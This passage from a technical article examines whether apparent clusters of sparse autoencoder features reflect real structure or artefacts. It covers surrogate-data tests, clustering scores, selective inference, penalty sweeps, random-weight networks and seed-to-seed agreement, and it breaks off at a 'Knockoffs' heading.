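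Fel and colleagues also suggest that a positive correlation between co-activation and similarity may be built into any linear reconstruction. Multiplying each pair's co-activation by its similarity and adding up the results gives the total squared length of the reconstructions, which can't be negative. But this sum includes each feature paired with itself, so it would be positive even if all atoms were perpendicular and pairs of different features added nothing. The argument therefore doesn't show that co-activation and similarity must be correlated across pairs of different features.

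The strongest sign of groups in this dictionary came from features that matter for the same task. The 100 most important features for classifying images, outlining objects or estimating depth were more similar to each other than randomly chosen features. Part of this is a selection effect, because a feature's importance depends on the inner product of its direction with the weights of a classifier for the task. The top 100 of 32,000 random directions, chosen by their inner product with one weight vector, would have an average similarity of about 0.012 instead of 0. Comparing the top features with a random subset does not control for this effect, which could be larger in a dictionary with uneven variance.

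Fel and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that DINOv2 builds its activations by adding up mixtures of landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours. In that case, an SAE could assign separate features to rabbits and foxes even if the activations fill the whole range between them.

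## Comparing clusters with those found in structureless data

The random directions and shuffled labels in the Gemma and DINOv2 studies each rule out one explanation for a group of features. They don't show what the same SAE training method and clustering algorithm would produce from activations that contain no groups. A researcher can measure this by generating such activations, training an SAE on them and clustering its features.

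### A surrogate test, step by step

Suppose the features of an SAE appear to form clusters. The test then runs as follows:

1. Calculate the mean and the covariance matrix Σ of the real activations. Σ contains the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair of neurons.
2. Draw the same number of artificial activations from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance. One way is to fill a vector z with independent draws from a standard bell curve and compute the mean plus Lz, where L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ.
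3. Train a new SAE on the artificial activations, with the same architecture, number of features, penalty and length of training.
4. Cluster its features with the same algorithm and settings, and calculate the same score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times with fresh artificial activations.
6. Count the artificial data sets that score at least as well as the original. If there are r of them, the p-value is (r + 1)/(B + 1).

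These artificial activations are surrogate data. For two neurons with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, L has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so it maps z = (1, −0.5) to (1, 0.2). A Gaussian has a single peak, so clusters in the new SAE's output come from the SAE, the clustering algorithm or chance.

The lowest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 surrogates and 0.01 with 99. Each surrogate requires a full training run, so the test takes much less compute with small SAEs.

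The surrogate needs the right covariance partly because the same λ would set more coefficients to zero if the surrogate activations were shorter than the real ones. Even with the right covariance, the new SAE may have a different L0, because Gaussian data aren't a sum of a few concepts. Training SAEs on a second set of surrogates, with λ adjusted to match the original L0, would show whether the difference in L0 affects the clusters. TopK SAEs don't need this adjustment because k sets their L0.

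Groups based on features that fire together need a more elaborate surrogate. The lobes study counted which features fired in each block of 256 tokens, and real blocks differ in topic. If the surrogate tokens were independent of each other, all surrogate blocks would be alike, and the real data would look more clustered simply because its blocks have different topics. The surrogate would therefore also have to preserve the similarity between tokens from the same document.

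### Why the surrogate must pass through the whole pipeline

Drawing the Gaussian at the last step, using the covariance of the codes or the decoder directions, avoids retraining but wrongly attributes the SAE's effects to the data.

Soft thresholding can make pure noise look clustered, even with a single feature. Suppose the inputs are noise, their inner products with the feature follow a standard normal distribution, and one-sided soft thresholding with λ = 1 turns these into codes. The code is zero for 84% of inputs. When k-means divides the codes into two groups, 23% of the variance remains within the groups, compared with 36% for Gaussian data with the same mean and variance as the codes. With 10,000 inputs, the Gaussian figure has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across samples, so the codes seem to be clustered by a margin of nearly 40 standard deviations. If the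 researcher matches the Gaussian data to the inner products and then applies the same threshold, 23% remains for both and the difference disappears.

Neuroscientists use a related test, ePAIRS, to find out whether neurons fall into types. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* measures the median angle between each neuron's response profile and its three nearest neighbours, then compares these angles with those from a Gaussian with the same covariance. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* first reduces the responses to 26 principal components, then samples the Gaussian in that reduced space. Sampling after the reduction does little harm, because principal components analysis is linear and turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian. An SAE's thresholds and training, however, are nonlinear. The lobes study gave its Gaussian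 cloud the covariance of the decoder directions, so its comparison couldn't separate the effects of training from the structure of the activations.

### What the usual scores assume

The **silhouette** compares each point's average distance a to the other points in its cluster with its average distance b to the points in the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

The silhouette score of a clustering is usually the average over all points, and it can be high even when there is no gap between the clusters. For points spread evenly along a line and split in the middle, it is 0.63. If every code uses only one atom, as almost all do on the quarter circle at a high penalty, the cosine distances within each group are zero and the silhouette is 1. The silhouette is also defined only for two or more clusters, so choosing the number of clusters by silhouette can never give the answer that there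 are none.

Averaging the silhouette over points gives large clusters more weight, as *Composite Silhouette* (2026) points out. If a cluster of 900 points averages 0.8 and one of 100 points averages 0.1, the overall score is 0.73. Averaging the two clusters equally gives 0.45, but small clusters may then count for too much. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) reports that the silhouette tends to underestimate the number of clusters when they are weakly separated. According to *Unveiling 3D Ocean Biogeochemical Provinces in the North Atlantic* (2025), it also favours convex clusters, even when curved ones are just as clearly separated.

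**SigClust** includes a comparison with a Gaussian. As described by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, it divides the data into two groups with k-means and calculates the cluster index:

CI = (squared distances to the group centres)/(squared distances to the overall mean)

The cluster index divides the sum of squares within the groups by the total sum of squares, so it is the share of variance that remains inside the groups. SigClust then simulates Gaussian data with the estimated covariance. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) specifies that each simulated data set goes through the same clustering as the original. The p-value is the share of simulated indices below the original one.

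For a Gaussian, the lowest possible index in a very large sample is

1 − (2/π) · v₁/(v₁ + … + v_d)

where v₁ to v_d are the variances along the principal components, largest first. The index is 0.36 in one dimension and 0.94 if the first component has 10% of the variance. An elongated cloud thus gets a lower index, so the surrogate has to be equally elongated.

Errors in the covariance estimate therefore matter. Huang and colleagues show that SigClust's original estimate can produce many false positives when one component has a very large variance. There are usually enough activations to estimate their covariance well, but an SAE with 16,384 decoder directions in 2,304 dimensions has only about seven directions per dimension. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance would range from about 0.39 to 1.89.

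SigClust can also miss small clusters. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) gives an example in which SigClust fails to confirm a split between a main group and outliers. If a rare concept makes up 1% of the inputs, the best two-group split may divide the other 99% instead.

The **gap statistic**, introduced by Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compares different numbers of clusters. *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) gives the formulas:

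W_k = Σ D_r/(2n_r)

Gap(k) = E*[log W_k] − log W_k

D_r is the sum of distances between all pairs of points in cluster r, which has n_r points, and the first sum runs over the k clusters. With squared distances, W_k is the k-means error. E* is the average over reference data without clusters. The method chooses the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) − s, where s is the standard error for k + 1 clusters. Unlike the silhouette, it can choose one cluster.

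The reference data are usually distributed uniformly, either over the range of each variable or over a box aligned with the principal components, as *Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012) explains. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites reports that the gap statistic tends to find too many clusters and can fail when clusters differ in density.

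**Hartigan's dip test** looks for more than one peak in a one-dimensional distribution. In the notation of *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014), the dip of a distribution F is

Dip(F) = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) is the share of values up to x, and G ranges over all distributions with at most one peak. The dip is 0 if F has a single peak and 0.25 for two equal groups with no spread inside them. The p-value usually comes from comparing the sample's dip with the dips of samples from a uniform distribution, which makes the test conservative for bell-shaped data.

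The following values for very large samples show how much the scores differ on the same data. In one dimension with squared distances, the gap statistic is higher for two clusters than for one if the cluster index is below 0.25.

| Values | Cluster index | Dip |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.36 | 0 |
| Evenly spread along a line | 0.25 | 0 |
| Evenly spread around a circle, projected onto a line | 0.19 | 0.06 |
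| Bell curve after soft thresholding at 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Bell curve after a JumpReLU threshold of 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Two equal groups with no spread | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the last row contains real groups, but the gap statistic would also indicate groups in the circle and in both sets of thresholded noise. Soft thresholding doesn't cause false positives in the dip test, because a spike at zero followed by a falling tail still has one peak. JumpReLU leaves an empty stretch between zero and the threshold, so the codes of every JumpReLU feature have a dip even if its inputs have none. Applying the dip test to the values before thresholding avoids this.

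The dip test can also be applied to data with many dimensions. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) uses it on the distances between all pairs of points, since clustered data should have many short distances, many long ones and few in between. Another option is to test each variable separately, but testing 16,384 features at the 5% level would produce up to about 820 false positives. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* therefore divides the significance level by the number of variables times the number of points.

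### Testing groups on the data that defined them

Another common check tests whether the averages of two clusters differ significantly. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes how this leads to "double dipping", which means using the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it.

For example, 100 points drawn from a standard bell curve have no groups, but if a clustering algorithm splits them in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6. An ordinary test uses a standard error of 0.2 for two groups of 50, so the difference is 8 standard errors and the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁵. The test assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at the values, but the algorithm put all the high values in one group.

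Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that fresh data don't solve this problem. They clustered one half of a structureless data set and assigned each point in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours. The ordinary test on the second half still gave far too many significant results. In the example above, the cut would again separate high values from low ones, so the group means of 100 fresh points would again differ by about 8 standard errors.

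Selective inference corrects for the choice of groups. Gao and colleagues compare the observed difference only with differences from data in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. They move the clusters together or apart along the line between their centres and record when the algorithm still returns them. In one illustration, the centres are 4 apart and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is then the probability of a distance of at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8 and that the true averages are equal. (The calculation also holds fixed some other aspects of the data, which makes it tractable but can reduce the test's power.)

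*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends this approach to k-means, and *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to hierarchical clustering to make the tests more powerful.

Data thinning splits each observation into independent parts, rather than splitting the set of observations (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023, *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*). For a Gaussian value x with a known variance, one can draw noise g with the same variance and use (x + g)/2 and (x − g)/2. If x is 1.2 and g is −0.4, the parts are 0.4 and 0.8. The first parts define the clusters and the second parts test them. In structureless data, the second parts are independent of the clusters, so an ordinary test works.

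*Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) explains that having to know the variance is a serious limitation. If the true variance is 1 and the researcher assumes 0.5, the two parts have a correlation of ⅓. In the example of 100 points, the clusters' means in the second part would then differ by about 2.7 standard errors, even though the data contain no groups. The researcher needs the variance within clusters, which is difficult to estimate before knowing whether there are any.

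A more basic problem for SAEs is that Gao and colleagues model each observation as a true value plus noise, but a network's activations follow exactly from the text, so it is unclear what should count as noise. The null hypothesis is also only that the two clusters have the same average true value. If temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 100 degrees and the noise is 1 degree, the averages of the upper and lower halves differ by 50 degrees. A valid test would correctly reject the null hypothesis even though there is no gap between the halves.

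Ordinary sample splitting does work for testing whether there is a gap. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) describes using one part of the data to find a direction that separates the clusters and the other part to run a dip test along that direction. The first part fixes the direction, so the hypothesis that the population has a single peak along it doesn't depend on the second part. The split also guards against directions that appear to separate clusters only because the search picked up noise.

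For an SAE, the direction could be the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs, and the second part should consist of other documents. The dip test should be applied to the activations rather than the codes, so that the SAE's thresholds don't affect the result. This takes far less compute than retraining, but it tests only whether the activations have a gap, not whether the decoder directions form groups. Detecting rare concepts also takes a lot of data, because a separate group with 1% of the points gives a dip of at most about 0.005, which takes roughly 9,000 points to detect at the 5% level.

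### Non-Gaussian data without clusters

If data score better than every Gaussian surrogate, this shows only that the data aren't Gaussian. The clustering entropy result in the lobes study has this limitation. Language model activations would not be Gaussian if they were sums of a few concepts, even if no concepts formed groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform or t-distributed data may not count as a single cluster under SigClust's definition.

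Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, replace the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution that still has only one peak. They scale each variable to a variance of 1 and smooth its histogram just enough to leave a single peak. Then they draw new values from the smoothed curve, with a correction that keeps the variance at 1, and multiply the results by a matrix like L to restore the covariance. They use the same cluster index as SigClust. (Their printed p-value counts surrogates with a higher index than the original, but a lower index means stronger clustering, so the inequality appears to be reversed.)

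They tested both methods on 100 simulations of each kind of data without clusters. The table gives the number of results significant at the 5% level. About five are expected by chance. The two SigClust columns use different estimates of the covariance.

| Data without clusters | One-peaked null | SigClust, sample covariance | SigClust, hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface of a sphere in five dimensions | 7 | 41 | 83 |
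| Independent Gaussian variables | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlated Gaussian variables | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| Heavy-tailed variables (t-distribution) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sphere is the most relevant case for SAEs because researchers think networks represent some concepts as circles or other hollow shapes. SigClust often reported clusters on the sphere, although its surface has no gaps. The heavy-tailed data were also far from Gaussian, but SigClust reported no clusters in them, so non-Gaussian data don't always produce a false positive.

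The one-peaked null isn't fully reliable either. In another simulation, which applied hierarchical clustering to 50 uniform and 25 Gaussian variables, it gave a significant result in 12 of 50 runs. SigClust did so in 15 runs or all 50, depending on the covariance estimate.

No single continuous null distribution suits every claim. A test for a single peak can reject points spread evenly around a circle, even though they form no clusters, because their projection onto a line has a peak at each end. To test whether a network stores the time of day as separate categories, a better surrogate would spread points evenly around a fitted circle and add the observed scatter around it. Training an SAE on these points shows how many groups would appear just because the SAE divides a continuous circle among its latents.

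If the claim is about features that fire together, one could shuffle each feature's activations across tokens separately and decode the result. This preserves how often and how strongly each feature fires but removes the tendency of features to fire together. It also preserves the decoder directions, so a new SAE trained on the decoded activations could reproduce any groups among those directions. To test those groups, a surrogate would need new directions, such as random ones with the same covariance. In both cases, the covariance of the decoded activations will not exactly match that of the originals, because the features no longer fire together in the same way.

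### Varying the penalty

A penalty sweep repeats the analysis at several values of λ. If the groups come from the threshold, their boundaries should move as λ changes. If they come from a gap in the data, hardly any inputs should change groups over some range of λ.

For example, take a fixed atom and two sets of inputs. In the first, the inner products with the atom follow a standard bell curve. In the second, 80% of them lie around 0 and 20% around 3, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. Soft thresholding then makes the following shares of inputs active:

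| λ | Bell curve | Two real groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 23.8% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 20.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 20.0% |

In the second set, almost no inputs lie between 1 and 2, so the same inputs are active at every value of λ in that range.

A trained SAE's dictionary also changes with λ, so it is better to compare how the inputs are grouped at each λ than to look for the same features. Each λ also needs its own surrogates, since a stronger penalty may create more groups from noise. If a researcher tries ten penalties and reports the one with the clearest clusters, each surrogate should go through the same ten penalties and the same selection. Otherwise, false positives become more likely. For example, if there were no real clusters, ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time.

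Another check is to replace L1 with a squared L2 penalty, which shrinks values without setting them to exactly zero. Groups of inputs that remain under the L2 penalty don't depend on L1's zeros. If the groups disappear, L1 didn't necessarily create them, because the L2 penalty may have mixed real concepts together. Replacing L1 with TopK is a weaker check because TopK imposes its own divisions.

### L1 on the weights of image classifiers

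Published evidence on changing the penalty is scarce. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a network's neurons divide into modules, and the choice of control changed the conclusion. This is not direct evidence about sparse codes, because it is an older result about small networks and image classifiers, and the L1 penalty applied to the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons.

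Filan and colleagues treated each network as a graph in which the strength of a link is the absolute value of a weight. Spectral clustering divided the neurons into 12 groups, X₁ to X₁₂, and the researchers scored the division by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ cut(X_i)/vol(X_i)

Here cut(X_i) is the total strength of the links that leave group i, and vol(X_i) is the sum of the link strengths of every neuron in the group, so links inside the group count twice. If two groups each have internal links with a total strength of 4 and the links between them have a total strength of 2, each group has a volume of 10 and the n-cut is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A low n-cut means that the network divides easily. Twelve equal groups chosen at random would have an n-cut of about 11.

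As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserved how many were large or close to zero but destroyed their arrangement. In convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, they shuffled the links between channels. They clustered 50 shuffled versions of each network in the same way as the original. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 had a p-value of 1/51, just under 0.02. The researchers call a low n-cut absolute clusterability, and a lower n-cut than in the shuffled versions relative clusterability.

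The table gives average results for networks before pruning, a later step that removed up to 90% of the weights. MLPs are plain layered networks without convolutions, and VGG is a larger convolutional network. Each row covers five training runs per penalty.

| Network and task | n-cut, no penalty | n-cut, L1 | n-cut, L1 after shuffling | L1 runs that beat all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
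| MLP, clothing | 9.88 | 8.41 | 7.21 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 10.69 | 10.31 | 5.30 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, clothing | 10.64 | 9.98 | 7.49 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs | 8.19 | 5.29 | 2.07 | 0 of 5 |
| MLP, polynomials | 9.81 | 9.21 | 9.28 | 3 of 5 |

L1 lowered the n-cut in every row, but on all five image tasks the shuffled control networks had an even lower n-cut. For the MLPs trained on digits, the real networks were about 18 standard deviations less clusterable than their shuffled versions. Without this control, L1 would seem to make networks more modular.

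A likely reason is that L1 leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling scatters the large weights, so small groups of neurons can end up with so little connection to the rest that separating them cuts very little weight. Filan and colleagues saw such unbalanced divisions in some networks trained with an L2 penalty and retrained those networks. If the shuffled networks were not filtered in the same way, the L2 networks would look less clusterable by comparison.

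The main exception is the polynomial task, in which an MLP calculated 512 polynomials of two numbers. Three of the five L1 networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles before pruning, and all five were afterwards. These polynomials share terms such as x²y², so a division of labour between neurons would make sense. Pruning also reversed the absolute result for MLPs on images. After pruning, the n-cut on digits was 10.06 with L1 and 8.88 without a penalty, and on clothing it was 9.94 with L1 and 8.69 without.

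Changing the penalty to L2 gave mixed results. Before pruning, all ten small convolutional networks trained with L2 were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, but only one of ten MLPs was on the same two tasks. The researchers conclude that L1 and L2 have "irregular effects on clusterability" and sometimes produce spuriously clusterable networks. The number of groups also matters. In a separate check of pruned MLPs trained without either penalty, most or all were more clusterable than their shuffled versions with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none were with 2.

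The shuffles test only the last step, because the weights already include the effects of training. A further experiment came closer to testing the whole pipeline by training MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout (a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training) memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles. Learning can therefore create modules even when the images have no structure. These experiments didn't use an L1 penalty, so they don't show what L1 would do with random data.

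A stricter shuffle moved only the non-zero weights of pruned networks and left the zeros in place. In the examples shown, trained with and without dropout, the networks were still more clusterable than these shuffles, but these shuffles were more clusterable than ordinary shuffles. Part of the modular structure was therefore in the pattern of zeros and part in the sizes of the remaining weights. A similar comparison for sparse codes could keep the same coefficients non-zero for each input and shuffle only their sizes.

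### The missing test on SAE features

No published study appears to retrain SAEs on surrogate activations and compare the resulting feature clusters with the originals. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) comes close, but it tests individual features. It uses model-X knockoffs, which are artificial copies of variables that preserve the correlations between them but have no connection of their own to the outcome. Features that are clearly more useful than their copies count as discoveries, and the method limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. Eight features that divide up the temperature range could all pass this test if each helped to predict the outcome, even though the eight groups they form would be spurious.

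A first study could use a small SAE and a single layer. Public SAEs would make poor originals unless the researchers could reproduce their training exactly, because any difference in training could affect the clusters. The study would need 39 training runs for each penalty: 19 for Gaussian surrogates, 19 for continuous non-Gaussian surrogates and one for a new original.

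## Testing whether the groups belong to the trained network

Even a group that passes every surrogate test may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. For example, weather reports from a cold country and a hot one could form two groups in an untrained network. Surrogate activations can't test for this because they replace the network's output without examining how the network produced it. The controls have to change the network itself, or the part of the SAE that supposedly learned something.

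### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

- the trained model;
- the model at initialisation, before any training;
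- the model with all its weights replaced by Gaussian noise, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same randomised model, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output);
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

The TopK SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, with k = 32. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on the texts that activated the feature most. It then used the explanation to judge whether the feature activates on highlighted tokens. The score is the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

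In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near 0.5. The randomised version's reconstruction measures were also closer to the trained version's than to the control's. The trained and randomised versions differed more in small models, which fits the finding by Bricken and colleagues that a random one-layer network scored clearly worse than a trained one.

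Features from random networks are easy to explain because many fire on a single token. One feature in an untrained network fired on "trainers", whether the word meant people or shoes. Another, in a randomised network, fired on "Stark" in Starkville, a company name and Tony Stark.

The entropy of each feature's token distribution, which measures how widely its activity spreads over different tokens, did separate the networks. It is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but the randomised models' features stayed simple. Some features of the trained models combined high entropy with a good explanation, as one would expect if they respond to a meaning that many words share. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations. They don't claim that SAEs extract no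 more from trained networks than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues also used toy models to examine why random networks give such results. Multiplying sparse data by a random matrix preserves the sparse structure, because the output is still a sum of a few directions. A random network can also create such structure. When they passed Gaussian data through a random two-layer network, L1 SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the input was sparse. Activations can therefore score better than Gaussian surrogates because of the network's architecture alone.

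These experiments tested features and scores, not clusters. The result of clustering the features would depend on which weights were random. Suppose the trained embeddings of "Monday" and "Tuesday" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A random matrix with 2,304 outputs would usually keep this similarity between 0.47 and 0.53, so a weekday group could remain in a network with untrained layers. Randomising the embeddings too would remove the initial similarity between the two words, and a group of similar decoder directions should disappear.

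Groups of features that fire in the same stretch of text are harder to remove by randomising the weights. Programming keywords appear together in code whatever the weights are, so a random network with one feature per keyword would still produce a code group. The lobes in the Gemma dictionary might therefore reappear in a randomised Gemma model. If they did, they would no longer be evidence that training created the distinction between code and prose, although the trained model could still use that distinction because it is already in the input.

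### Random dictionaries for a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. They froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They report that the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, these scores come from different baselines. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen one, and no baseline did equally well on everything. The following results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

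| SAE | Explained variance | Concept from one feature | Concept from five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is therefore evidence of control, but the frozen decoder's 0.55 hardly is. In layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the agreement there means little.

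Over three training runs per SAE, the fully trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of single-feature prediction and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Training the dictionary therefore helps, but less than one would expect if good scores required learned directions.

In the same study's synthetic test, three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43%. In an easier version, where all 3,200 directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK still recovered only three directions, although it explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on active features. They doubt that the advantage carries over to language models, because frozen TopK SAEs also stayed close to trained ones there.

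Korznikov and colleagues didn't look for clusters in any of these dictionaries, but their synthetic data would suit such a test well. The true directions are random and contain no groups, so any cluster among the learned directions would be spurious.

Each frozen baseline would also rule out something different if the claim were about clusters. Training can't cluster a frozen decoder's directions, because they never change. The version in the table drew its directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so it shows how much clustering a given algorithm finds in an elongated cloud with no groups. Its encoder is trained, so its features can still form groups by firing together, and these groups don't depend on learned decoder directions.

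The soft-frozen decoder can form clusters despite its constraint. If every direction keeps 0.8 of its own random start and adds 0.6 of one shared direction, any two have a similarity of 0.6², or 0.36. That is far above the 0.02 typical of random directions, so a cluster in this baseline could still come from training.

The Gemma lobes were not compared with a control that used random encoder directions, and an SAE with a frozen encoder comes close to that control. It differs because its decoder still learns to fit the random features' firing patterns, which can give similar directions to features that fire in similar texts. If the frozen encoder's lobes matched its decoder directions as well as the original lobes did, that match would not require learned encoder features. The test would also take little compute, since each of these SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU.

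### Agreement between training runs

An SAE's training starts from random weights set by a seed, so researchers can train several SAEs that differ only in their seed and check which features recur. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using TopK SAEs with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia 160M. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other using the Hungarian algorithm, which maximises the average similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights gave the same match, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

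Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of the features were shared between runs, and only 30% in SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Some unshared features had very good explanations, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. They therefore regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

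Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared types of SAE, each with 16,384 features:

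| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although SAEs for the random model could still get high interpretability scores. Agreement between seeds can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one when automatic explanations can't.

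Matching features across runs also addresses a worry raised by the soft-frozen baseline. Korznikov and colleagues found that one SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. But if two features from different runs each keep a similarity of 0.8 with their unrelated random starts, their similarity to each other can't exceed about 0.36. For two features that moved equally far to match at 0.7, each one's similarity with its start must have fallen to 0.55 or less. Matching features have therefore moved a long way towards something in the activations.

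This reasoning requires the SAEs to start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose report that DeepMind's interpretability team told them all Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. Agreement between those SAEs may therefore come partly from the shared seed.

L1 SAEs were the most reproducible, and Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with L1 than with TopK, but reproducible features can still be wrong. An L1 penalty can lead every run to the same axes, as in the object embeddings, and it favours absorption in every run. K-means likewise split a structureless cloud into the same two halves each time. In both seed studies, all runs used the same text in the same order, so a group that reflects a quirk of that text would also recur.

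Failure to match can be equally misleading, because different runs can divide the same real structure differently. Suppose a concept fills several dimensions, and each SAE represents it with one perpendicular direction per dimension and the opposite of each. Both SAEs can then reconstruct every point in the concept's space. But if the two sets of directions are rotated at random relative to each other, fewer features match as the number of dimensions grows. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, every feature has a match in two dimensions, about 90% do in three, 61% in five and 16% in ten.

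Tiling can cause the same failure along a curve that winds through many dimensions. For example, a network might give each hour of the day a direction nearly orthogonal to the others. One SAE could have a feature for midnight and 1 a.m., while another has one for 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. Their decoder directions would have a similarity of about 0.5. If all the other pairs were offset in the same way, no features would match, even though both SAEs cover the same 24 hours.

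On a plain circle, by contrast, every feature can match even when the boundaries differ. If one SAE divides the circle into eight arcs and another shifts all the boundaries by half an arc, the nearest directions have a similarity of 0.92, which counts as a match. To test a claim about groups, it is therefore better to compare how the SAEs sort the same inputs, or where their boundaries fall, than to count matching features.

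Gerasimov and colleagues compared whole sets of features and found that the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. They argue that different runs often produce different axes within a shared space. Bhalla and colleagues similarly recommend shifting focus from single directions to coherent groups of atoms.

A synthetic experiment partly supports this explanation. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this low probability, because if four directions are evenly spaced in a plane, every other direction in it is within 45° of at least one of them. The learned directions must have left parts of the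 plane uncovered or mixed in features from outside it.

The shared space in GPT-2 is also large. The unstable features had an effective dimension (a count that gives less weight to directions with little variance) of about 60% of the layer's width. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside any space that size, so agreement on this space is much weaker evidence for a particular group than agreement on a plane or a circle would be.

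### Knockoffs

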